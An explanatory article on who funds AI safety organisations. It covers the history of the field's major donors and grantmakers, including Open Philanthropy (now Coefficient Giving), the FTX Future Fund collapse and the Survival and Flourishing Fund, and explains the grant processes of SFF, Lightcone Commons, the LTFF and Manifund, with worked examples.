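# Who funds AI safety organisations: a few large grantmakers and the gaps left for small projects

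## Where AI safety money comes from: a short history

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, including systems that pursue goals their makers never intended and the misuse of powerful models. People do this work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and hundreds of independent projects, many of them non-profits. Most of the independent projects depend on charitable grants, and most of that money comes from a few very rich donors and the organisations that advise them. The largest of those organisations is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

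### What the organisations do, and why they need grants

Technical researchers study how to make a model follow its users' intentions, how to read what goes on inside it, and how to limit the damage if it misbehaves. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. METR, an American non-profit, measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. Policy groups draft rules and brief officials, and training programmes such as the MATS fellowship and BlueDot Impact bring new people into the field. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers charity, counts METR's measurements among the influential work that relies on philanthropy, along with the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws in the United States. (80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.)

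Little AI safety work earns money. A policy paper has no obvious customer, and an evaluator that charged the companies whose models it tests would depend on them for income. Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that competition leads each company to spend too little on safety, because a company that builds a more capable model gets the rewards immediately, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall mostly on other people. Coefficient relies on persuading donors of such claims, but this is the standard economic argument about pollution, and it allows for some safety spending by the companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture together spent perhaps $32 million on safety teams in 2023, a rough estimate based on guesses about team sizes and salaries.

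A grant is money that the giver doesn't expect back, and a grantmaker is whoever decides where it goes, even if the money belongs to someone else. A recipient can spend general support however it chooses, while a restricted grant is tied to a stated project or timetable. Some funders publish a request for proposals, which describes the work they want and invites bids. Others take no applications and look for grantees themselves.

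Figures for giving can refer to pledges, awards or payments. A pledge is only a stated intention to give. An award, or commitment, is a decision to fund a named recipient, and may be paid out over several years. Grant databases usually list the full amount of a five-year award in the year it was decided, which is one reason annual totals in this field vary so much.

Funders differ mainly in whose money they give and who decides where it goes. A foundation gives from its own fund, which often comes from a single family's fortune. The most important one for AI safety is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A donor adviser researches the options and recommends grants to wealthy clients, who then pay for them. Longview Philanthropy mostly works this way, and so did Coefficient Giving for most of its history, with Good Ventures as its main client.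 A pooled fund combines money from many donors and lets its managers choose the grants. Some pooled funds take donations from anyone, while others accept only large donors.

In regranting, a funder gives a budget to a chosen person, the regrantor, who makes grants from it on their own judgement. Manifund, an online platform where proposals and donations are public, runs a regranting programme.

Governments and companies also fund AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, describes a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute, to which charities and AI companies also contribute. It also covers AI Forge, a programme of two American government research agencies that offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged British researchers computing time that it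 valued at $250 million over five years. Funders and recipients overlap a good deal. BlueDot Impact, for example, receives grants from Coefficient Giving and also makes grants.

### Small donors and a few patrons

The oldest organisation in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford followed in 2005. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists the key funders of these early years as Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype.

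Their gifts look small now. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list last updated in April 2026, lists total donations of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 from Tallinn personally. Thiel seems to have stopped donating to the field after 2015. MIRI also had many smaller donors, and has had 4,813 contributors in all. Soares (2015), then its executive director, reported that that year's summer fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 people, more than any previous MIRI fundraiser.

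AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, about the size of one mid-sized grant today. MIRI and the Oxford institute accounted for nearly all of it. The estimate covers only organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligent machines. It excludes the research computer scientists were already doing on software verification and control, which might have proved useful.

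Elon Musk increased the scale of AI safety funding in 2015. That January, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Soon afterwards, Musk promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI issued a request for proposals, and nearly 300 applicants responded. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in planned awards.

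Musk and Open Philanthropy both funded this round, though accounts often credit Musk alone. FLI had set aside only $6 million of Musk's gift for the first wave, and Open Philanthropy, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000. Howie Lempel, a programme officer, had read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a co-founder of Anthropic. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy contributed because the two concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded.

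The terms of Musk's gift caused a second problem. FLI had to spend the money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, but many applicants wanted support for only one or two years. Funding any of these shorter projects would have made it hard for FLI to spend its full budget. Open Philanthropy's contribution did not have that restriction, which solved the problem.

The winners included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center; and a policy centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge. GiveWell's staff valued the round as the first set of grants that openly sought mainstream academic work on AI safety, and the money seems to have spread that work across more organisations. AI Impacts found that by 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes and total spending had reached perhaps $6.6 million. Some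 of the growth in spending came only from higher salaries, since several researchers had moved from non-profits to better-paid jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Open Philanthropy and the funds beside it

Open Philanthropy began as a side project of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence and recommend them to donors of all sizes. Their work helped give rise to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar. In 2011 they opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any cause, and partnered with Tuna and Moskovitz. The partners renamed the project Open Philanthropy in 2014.

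By then the Open Philanthropy Project was a different kind of organisation from its parent, GiveWell. *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017) describes its audience as a few major philanthropists and its preference as important, neglected causes where success was uncertain but could be very large. GiveWell had a reputation for caution to protect, and the two organisations separated in June 2017.

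The new body was legally a company rather than a charity, so its staff could recommend investments in businesses or political donations where they thought those would do more good than a grant. The company employed people and gave advice, while the money for grants came from Good Ventures or from donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts.

Open Philanthropy made AI risk one of its priorities in 2015, and Karnofsky named it a major priority for 2016. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to the new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. In March 2017 it awarded $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory little more than a year old, and later that year it gave $3.75 million to MIRI. In 2019 its five-year grant of $55 million launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute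 in Washington. In 2021 it gave Russell's centre another $11 million over five years.

Awards of that size made the annual figures rise unevenly. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical analysis of 107 awards, estimates that funding rose by about $9 million each year between 2015 and 2021, adjusted for inflation, though individual years varied widely around that trend. The grant database shows about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. Totals also depend heavily on the counting method. 80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, less than a third of the $30 million award to OpenAI. Presumably that estimate leaves OpenAI out or counts money when grantees spent it.

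Open Philanthropy changed its name again on 18 November 2025, to Coefficient Giving. According to its article *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its staff had been "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history, and outsiders reasonably thought the two organisations were the same. By 2025 the staff were also advising other donors, who had given over $100 million across all causes in 2024 and more than twice that by the following November. The organisation turned its internal programmes into funds that other philanthropists could join, though Good Ventures remained the main source of money.

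Two other funders developed in the same years, and both supported people whom Open Philanthropy was less likely to reach. In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism announced EA Funds, a set of pooled funds open to public donations. One of these, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), came to specialise in individuals and very new projects before it closed in August 2026. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, roughly a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. The LTFF was never fully separate from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $3.1 million in 2023, a year in which the LTFF made $6.67 million in grants.

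The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grew out of Tallinn's personal giving. At the end of 2017 Tallinn gave about $5 million to the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Andrew Critch had set up to assist researchers. In 2019 the charity handed its grantmaking over to SFF, which uses software to combine several evaluators' separate judgements into a recommended list of grants. Tallinn's donations rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, most of them through SFF.

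*Timeline of AI safety* attributes much of this rise to the price of Ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, and to Tallinn's 2020 giving pledge. Other donors' giving also followed that market. A boom in 2017 had already brought MIRI a burst of gifts that it couldn't match in later years. The first large donor listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* is an anonymous Ether investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, has given the institute $5.4 million. In 2021 FLI received cryptocurrency worth $665 million at the time, many times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety in that period.

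### The FTX Future Fund

By early 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX and a committed effective altruist, had the most conspicuous cryptocurrency fortune. That February, he and other FTX executives launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. Its staff announced that they planned to distribute at least $100 million within the year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion.

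By the end of June they had already made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all their causes. They had also recruited about a hundred regrantors, so that researchers might find a funder among people they already knew. For many people in the field, this was the first time money had seemed plentiful.

The Future Fund awarded a modest part of its money to AI safety, about $20 million between February and June and an estimated $32 million by August. The largest award was $5 million to Ought, a non-profit that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, was awarded $1.5 million for alignment theory, and a student programme in machine learning safety $490,000. These figures come from the fund's own list of awards, and grantees may have received less. People from FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, also led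 a large investment round in Anthropic, which was separate from the Future Fund's grants.

In early November customers tried to withdraw deposits that FTX did not have. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

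Grantees who were still waiting for their money had to find other funding or stop. Those who had already been paid faced a different risk, because the managers of a bankrupt company can sometimes reclaim money it paid out before it failed. Payments made after about 11 August 2022, within three months of the filing, were the most exposed. An organisation that had hired staff on the basis of an FTX grant might therefore not know whether it could safely use the money to pay them.

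In October 2023 the managers of the bankrupt exchange FTX went to court to get records of $6.5 million it had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. At the end of that year the two Effective Ventures charities, which then housed EA Funds and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, all they had received from FTX sources in 2022.

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost Future Fund support to apply for emergency grants. Ajeya Cotra had only just begun making technical AI safety grants there, and within weeks this emergency work took up all of Cotra's time. Ordinary grantmaking in that programme did not resume until late January 2023.

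Emergency grants could save projects already under way, but they could not replace the money people had expected from FTX in later years. By one guess at the time, this was several hundred million dollars a year across all long-term causes. Although that money had never been available to spend, researchers had left jobs and founders had drawn up budgets expecting it.

### From 2023 to today

New funders appeared within months. Tallinn backed Lightspeed Grants, a scheme for making grant decisions quickly. Manifund began regranting. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps. SFF's own total reached $33 million in 2023.

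ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in the month FTX failed, attracted money from new funders. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023. In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned $20 million in safety research grants over two years, with $5 million of that from Open Philanthropy. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set up a research fund of just over $10 million in October, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants in December. In 2024, however, Good Ventures stopped funding some kinds of work.

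Manifund's list for 1 November 2026 shows how much the sums have grown since then. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder, with $409 million in recorded grants in 2025 and a plan to allocate $1 billion in 2026, though the planned sum covers catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, and Manifund estimates $250 million for 2026. Longview Philanthropy directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and at one point advertised a 2026 target of $200 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, may go from $30 million to as much as $100 million, and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, hopes to raise a similar sum. SFF recommended about $34 million in 2025 and $63 million in its main 2026 round, in which Moskovitz joined Tallinn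 as a funder. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme on the same model, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, and AISTOF may reach $40 million, up from about $15 million. Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, the German GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, are smaller, each with an expected $20 million or less for the year. Most of the 2026 figures are plans or estimates, and some money is counted twice because several of these funders give through one another.

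## How the main funders choose their grants

Some of these funders let AI safety projects apply through a form, while at others applicants have to wait for staff to contact them. The number of people who must approve a grant also varies. Manifund needs only one person to agree, while a typical grant from Coefficient Giving needs approval from an investigator, the investigator's manager, senior leadership and finally the body that pays.

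### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's staff find most of their grantees themselves. Its *Grantmaking Process* divides the work into five stages. In the first, a grant investigator identifies a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. If the investigator is still interested, they write a short case for a manager or another senior colleague. This early check spares applicants from preparing detailed documents for grants that senior staff are unlikely to approve.

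Once a senior colleague agrees, the investigator looks at what the applicant would do, why it would matter, what might go wrong and how they would use grants of different sizes. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though a complex or multi-year grant can take four to six months. The investigator then sends a fuller case to their manager and senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks. Sometimes they ask for changes first, such as a narrower project or money for another staff member.

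Coefficient calls this decision "conditional approval", because another body still has to pay. Staff send a formal recommendation to a sister organisation called Coefficient Giving Advisors, or to an outside partner such as Good Ventures or a charity that holds donor-advised funds. The partner does legal checks and makes the binding decision.

Good Ventures can in principle refuse any grant that Coefficient asks it to fund, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone ahead, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked for a delay or cancellation. That rate is a poor measure of Good Ventures' influence, because when a donor rules out a whole kind of work in advance, as Good Ventures did in 2024, staff stop proposing grants for it.

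In 2024 the median wait between formal approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and American non-profits, and 40 days for non-profits elsewhere. For universities it was 50 days in the United States and 76 abroad. After payment, the investigator usually checks on progress about every six months. Coefficient doesn't require written reports unless the law requires them, but a grantee who wants more money when the grant ends has to go through another investigation.

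Certain senior staff have small budgets for "discretionary" grants, which skip the standard approvals. Renewals of similar size and proposals submitted through an open call can skip the first stage.

Because staff start talking to people early, they can change a project as well as choose it, whereas a panel scoring a written request can only accept or reject it. Jason Gross, a researcher, once asked a Coefficient grantmaker for $10,000 for computing time on an experiment. The grantmaker encouraged Gross to think bigger, and after several conversations awarded $1 million to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software behaves correctly.

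However, people the staff don't know may never get that first conversation. Requests for proposals partly make up for this. According to Manifund, Coefficient had two open on 1 November 2026, one for training, media, career advice and other ways of bringing people into the field, and one for programmes and events on catastrophic risks. Coefficient promised decisions on both within three months. The team running them also accepted applications for related work that fitted neither call.

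Coefficient's newest open call is for people who want to start organisations. Project Tailwind, which began on 9 September 2026, offers three sizes of funding, set out in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

- Pre-seed funding is $200,000 to $2 million. It gives a founder 9 to 18 months to develop an idea, recruit a team and test the approach.
- Seed funding is $2 million to $20 million, and pays for a team to launch an organisation and expand it over 18 to 36 months.
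- Scale funding runs from $20 million to $200 million or more. It is for new organisations with exceptional founding teams and for established ones that want to grow or add a programme.

A founder begins with an expression of interest. Coefficient invites promising candidates to send a proposal covering their track record and plans, then to attend a short pitch meeting. The strongest candidates may go straight to the meeting. Coefficient aims to decide and pay soon afterwards. Individuals can get pre-seed money before setting up a legal entity. The only companies Coefficient will consider are public-benefit corporations, which have a social purpose written into their legal form.

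Tailwind's staff don't expect to reply to everyone. Software discards submissions that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI, or that it flags as written by AI. AI-writing detectors make mistakes, so some founders may be wrongly rejected without learning why.

Tailwind is still partly a staff-led search. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, more direct outreach, and pitch days run with other organisations. It argues that aviation, medicine and finance all have inspectors, regulators or auditors, that AI has only begun to acquire them, and that a shortage of founders is holding this back. The smallest Tailwind grant is eight times the LTFF's median AI safety grant, so the call is little use to a researcher who needs six months' salary. Coefficient's programme for people changing careers moved to BlueDot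 Impact the same month.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF asks a group of evaluators to judge applications separately, and its funder decides how much to trust each one. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process". Twelve evaluators took part in 2025, including Nate Soares of MIRI and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The group changes each time, and SFF aims for a mix of outlooks.

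Each evaluator reads the applications, investigates some, and draws a curve for each applicant they might support. The curve shows how much good the evaluator thinks each further dollar would do (its marginal value). In 2021 evaluators set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. A researcher who badly needs $50,000 and could do nothing with more would have a curve that starts high and falls to zero at $50,000. A large institute might have one that starts lower but extends into the millions. A score out of ten could rank these two applicants, but it wouldn't show how much to give each.

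The evaluators read one another's notes, meet to discuss the cases where they disagree most, and then revise their curves. Meanwhile, the funder can read the notes and watch recordings of the discussions. The funder then draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator, showing how useful the first dollar spent as that person advises would be, and how quickly further dollars would lose value.

Software combines the two sets of curves by handing out the money in small steps ($1,000 each in 2021). At each step, it picks the evaluator through whom the funder most wants to spend the next dollar and gives the money to the applicant that evaluator most wants to fund. It then moves along both curves and repeats. Until a deadline fixes the evaluators' figures, anyone can change a curve and immediately see how the grants would change. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process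 Recommendations Announcement*, the funder can also adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a funder has $300,000 to give in steps of $100,000. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, are considering a laboratory that tests AI models, a training course and an unusual theory project. The table shows how much each evaluator values the first, second and third $100,000 for each applicant.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
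|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 10, 7, 3 | 6, 5, 1 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Training course | 8, 4, 0 | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 3, 0 |
| Theory project | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 3, 0 | 4.5, 1.5, 0 |

The funder trusts Ana slightly more than Ben. It values successive steps through Ana at 10, 7 and 4, and through Ben at 8, 5 and 2.

1. Ana's 10 beats Ben's 8, so Ana directs the first $100,000. It goes to the laboratory.
2. A second step through Ana is worth only 7 to the funder, while a first step through Ben is still worth 8. Ben gives $100,000 to the theory project.
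3. Ana's 7 now beats Ben's 5. Ana values the course's first $100,000 at 8 and the laboratory's second at 7, so the course gets the money.

Each applicant ends up with $100,000. A committee that averaged the two evaluators' figures would have spent its money where the averages were highest (8, 7 and 6), giving the laboratory $200,000, the course $100,000 and the theory project nothing.

Ben's enthusiasm was enough only because the funder trusted Ben. If the funder had valued all three steps through Ana at 9 or more, Ana would have directed the whole sum and the result would have matched the committee's. Ana cannot block the theory project, even if Ana thinks it is harmful, and can only try to persuade Ben or the funder. The rule therefore protects unusual mistakes as well as unusual good ideas.

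Several of SFF's 2025 grants were of this kind. SFF ran three groups of evaluators in parallel: a Main Track, a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track, which looked for ways to prevent concentrations of power. AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, received $200,000, all from the Freedom Track. That track also supplied $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000.

In 2025, SFF added a thirteenth, artificial evaluator, whose curves averaged those of the other twelve. It allocated nothing to AI Safety Camp or MIRI. Because it took turns with the real evaluators, they may have met both applicants' needs before it reached them, so the result doesn't show that a committee would have rejected either one. Most of the $3.58 million it allocated went to organisations with wider support, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a research non-profit.

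The funder can trust a few evaluators with very large sums. SFF expected the three Freedom Track evaluators to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six people on the Main Track. The whole round came to $34.33 million, well above the estimate of $10 million to $20 million. In 2026, Manifund put the Freedom Track's total at $31.22 million, against the same estimate of $2 million to $4 million. Applicants therefore can't rely much on the advertised budgets when planning.

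Conflicts of interest also matter less than they would in a vote. Under SFF's 2021 rules, an evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but could not fund it. The applicant could get nothing if that evaluator was its only supporter on the panel, but it would lose little if it had one or two others, since any of them could provide the money. In 2025, the Main Track evaluators included Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both help run MIRI, and MIRI still did very well from evaluators on another track.

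SFF awards some of its money as matching pledges. It promises to match outside donations at a set rate, such as one dollar for every two, and pays only when the applicant has raised them. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total took this form, including $1,392,000 of MIRI's award. Applicants who accepted a matching pledge got a boost in the calculation. SFF hopes the pledges will make its grantees less dependent on it, but grantees also have to do more fundraising before they can spend the award.

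The S-process's main weakness is that evaluators have too little time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a round with more than 200 applications and an official allowance of 30 hours per evaluator. That is less than nine minutes per application, even before subtracting time for meetings. Mowshowitz has consistently exceeded the allowance, sometimes several times over, and still felt short of time in 2026 despite already knowing many of the applicants. Evaluators only have to skim every application and can leave the detailed work to others, but *SFF is very suboptimal* criticises the process, arguing that evaluators divided the work badly and had too little information about particular organisations. If few evaluators examine an application closely, one person's enthusiasm for it may be based on very little information.

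### Speculation Grants

A full SFF round takes six to eight months. For the main 2026 round, applications closed on 22 April, SFF published its recommendations on 30 September, and it expected to pay by the end of the year. An organisation that can't wait that long may get a Speculation Grant, which a single person can approve.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets about 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, approve grants. Together they have about $20 million to allocate, up from $4 million when the scheme began. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* lists a typical budget of $400,000 per Speculator and an average of around $500,000. A Speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, though SFF sets no deadline. Most recipients have their money within a month of approval.

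A Speculation Grant works like an advance. If an organisation gets $50,000 early and evaluators in the next round recommend $200,000, SFF pays the remaining $150,000. If they recommend less than the advance, the organisation keeps the whole advance. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when the evaluators recommended $289,000, so it kept almost $145,000 more than their recommendation.

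The Speculator's budget depends on how the evaluators later judge the grants made from it. In SFF's example, Alice starts with $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute. At the next round, the evaluators judge that this $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best grants. Tallinn separately sets the rate for topping up Speculators' budgets. At three to one, Alice gets $99,000 back, which brings the budget to $249,000. At one to one, it would be $183,000. Alice never owns this money and can only give it away.

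The system rewards Speculators for spotting projects early that the next evaluators will like. A Speculator can still back a project the evaluators will probably dislike, but each such grant is likely to leave less money for the next one. Over time, this should shift money towards Speculators whose taste resembles the evaluators'.

A Speculation Grant is the usual way into a Survival and Flourishing Fund round. The fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have one, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. An evaluator can add an application that no Speculator supported, but this rarely happens. Most applicants therefore need to persuade a Speculator first and an evaluator later.

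The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also makes some grants that nobody applied for. In 2024, it created an Initiative Committee to choose the recipients, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF was much closer to the committee in the example. Anyone could apply, including individuals without an organisation. One manager investigated the application and recommended a decision, and the other managers could then score it from −5 to +5. The fund normally made the grant if the average score passed a threshold, which the managers raised when money was short.

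Averaging makes it hard for one enthusiastic manager to get a grant approved. A +5 and two zeros average 1.7, and a fourth manager's −3 would lower that to 0.5. Under the S-process, the same +5 could have been decisive, and the −3 would have had no effect. But the investigating manager usually knew far more about the application than anyone else, so their opinion probably influenced the decision more than their share of the average would imply.

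The method suited small requests. The LTFF usually granted $10,000 to $150,000, according to Manifund, and rarely more than $300,000. When it closed, its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, makes grants in the same range but has one full-time head and two part-time advisers instead of a group of managers. It aims to reply in six to eight weeks but has warned applicants that replies may take longer.

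### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped build SFF's software, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to make the S-process available to more donors. SFF had one funder for most of its history. Having several creates a new problem, because each would prefer that the others pay for the projects they all support. Donating early to a good charity only saves the other donors money, unlike investing early in a good company, which gets the investor a larger share of it.

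Under the rule in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in that round. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $2 million, and both want a project to receive $600,000, the first pays $500,000 and the second pays $100,000.

Donors may also disagree about how much total funding a project should get. If the larger donor would fund it up to a total of $300,000 and the smaller donor up to $400,000, they share the first $300,000, with the larger donor paying $250,000 and the smaller donor $50,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $100,000 alone. The same rule applies when donors follow the same evaluator, or when evaluators choose the same project.

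Each donor describes an order of funding instead of numerical curves. The donor funds one project until a second becomes equally valuable, then funds both until a third does, and so on. The order can include projects, evaluators, or both. Habryka suggests that donors allow about 10 hours to choose among evaluators they don't know, and 50 to choose projects directly. Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they followed. The fee on the $600,000 grant would be $30,000. Lightcone reduces its fees for large donors.

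The rule doesn't entirely remove the temptation to let others pay. In the first example, the smaller donor could leave the project off the list, let the larger donor pay the whole $600,000, and spend the spare $100,000 on something nobody else wants. The main defence is that donors and evaluators can normally see one another's orders. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, concedes that people can game the system but thinks others would notice. That seems plausible for a small group whose members expect to meet again in the next round, but it would be harder to rely on with hundreds of donors who don't know one another.

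At the end of a round, whenever a donor changes an amount, all the others get a chance to respond. The round closes only when every donor has approved their own list. Donors then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars those who miss the deadline from future rounds. Nobody can veto a grant another donor wants to make.

Habryka also dropped several of SFF's requirements. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, so a specialist can stick to one subject. Their pay depends on how much money donors entrust to them, and an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000. This should attract capable people who couldn't afford to do the work for free. But evaluators would earn nothing for advising a donor to hold money back until better projects appear, so they may be less likely to give that advice.

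Lightcone Commons' application form is short, with four required sections on the project, the use of the money, the people involved and the practical details. *Apply for funding* invites individuals, charities and companies from almost anywhere to apply, although it warns that payments to Russia and India are close to impossible. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied. For urgent cases, a donor can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants, and the next round refunds that budget if it supports the same project.

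The first round took applications until 23 August 2026. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announced that the donors had decided the round's grants by November. Habryka originally planned a round every three months but now hopes to hold one every month.

### Manifund's regrantors and Longview's advice

Manifund began regranting in 2023 with about $2 million. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* introduced 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Most of this money came from one anonymous donor. An applicant posts a public proposal, and any regrantor who likes it can fund it without asking the others. The public can also contribute to the project or to a regrantor's budget.

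A good regrantor may already know the applicant's work, and can decide within days on grants too small to justify a long investigation. The Falcon Fund, a $500,000 pool on Manifund managed by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, mainly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. However, regrantors may favour their friends or miss a flaw that a colleague would have spotted.

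Funders have tried different safeguards against this. SFF raises or lowers a Speculator's budget depending on how later evaluators judge the grants. Lightcone's donors can do the same for the people they give budgets to. Manifund puts proposals and donations on a public website, where anyone can criticise a bad choice. Public scrutiny is cheaper than a formal review, but it works only if someone looks, and it rules out projects that need confidentiality.

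Longview Philanthropy advises donors. It designs a giving strategy for each client and then looks for organisations that fit it. Manifund reports that Longview offers this service to people who give at least $1 million a year, and that its private pooled funds accept donors who give more than $100,000. One of these funds, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, to September 2025. Longview occasionally issues a request for proposals but had none open at the start of November 2026. Otherwise, an organisation has to be visible enough for Longview's staff to find it, and a project they like still has to appeal to a particular client.

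### Speed, size and the power to refuse

The times and sizes below come from the funders' own published terms and from Manifund's figures for 1 November 2026.

| Route | Speed | Usual size | Who can apply | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, standard grant | 1–3 months to investigate, then weeks to approve and pay | $12,000 to $160 million; average about $1.8 million in 2025 | Mainly people whom staff approach; some open calls | Investigator, senior staff, paying body |
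| Project Tailwind | Rapid after the pitch meeting; no fixed limit | $200,000 to $200 million or more | Founders of AI safety organisations | Tailwind's filter and staff, paying body |
| SFF round | 6–8 months | About $16,000 to $2 million in 2025 | Charities, projects with a charity as sponsor, some companies | Funders; in practice also Speculators |
| Speculation Grant | From one week | $10,000 to $520,000 per recipient in 2025 | As for an SFF round | Each Speculator, for their own budget |
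| LTFF, now the Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks, often longer | $10,000 to $150,000 | Individuals and organisations | The managers, by average score at the LTFF |
| Lightcone Commons | About 2 months in the first round | No set range | Individuals, charities and companies | Each donor, for their own money |
| Manifund regrantor | Days | Up to $500,000 | Anyone willing to post a public proposal | Each regrantor, for their own budget |
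| Longview Philanthropy | No published timetable | No published range | Organisations that staff approach; occasional open calls | Longview's staff, then the client |

Funding is fastest where one person can approve a grant. These grants also tend to be smaller, which is sensible because a mistaken grant of $20,000 does far less damage than one of $20 million. SFF and Lightcone combine quick decisions by individuals with a slower group review. Along with Manifund, they are the best prospects for an applicant with one well-informed supporter and several doubters. The doubters would have had more power at the LTFF, and at Coefficient one sceptical senior manager can be enough to end an investigation.

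SFF recommends money to an individual only if a registered charity has agreed to act as fiscal sponsor, receiving the grant on the individual's behalf and taking on the legal and accounting duties. Lightcone arranges this itself for individuals whose work counts as charitable. SFF also requires grantees by default to make their results open source or open access, with exceptions where publication would defeat the purpose.

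The people who administer a fund can also refuse grants, even where the rules give nobody a veto. Lightcone's charity and company may decline to process a grant, although a donor can still pay the recipient directly. In SFF's disputed 2026 round, the company that runs the process did not forward some of the grants evaluators had recommended.

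## The case against relying on a few funders

Many people who want more money for AI safety also worry that one organisation decides where most of it goes. They compare the field to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. If a mine is the only employer in a valley, it can pay low wages because the miners have nowhere else to work. Grantees don't exactly sell anything to Coefficient Giving, but they are in a similar position if nobody else could fund their work.

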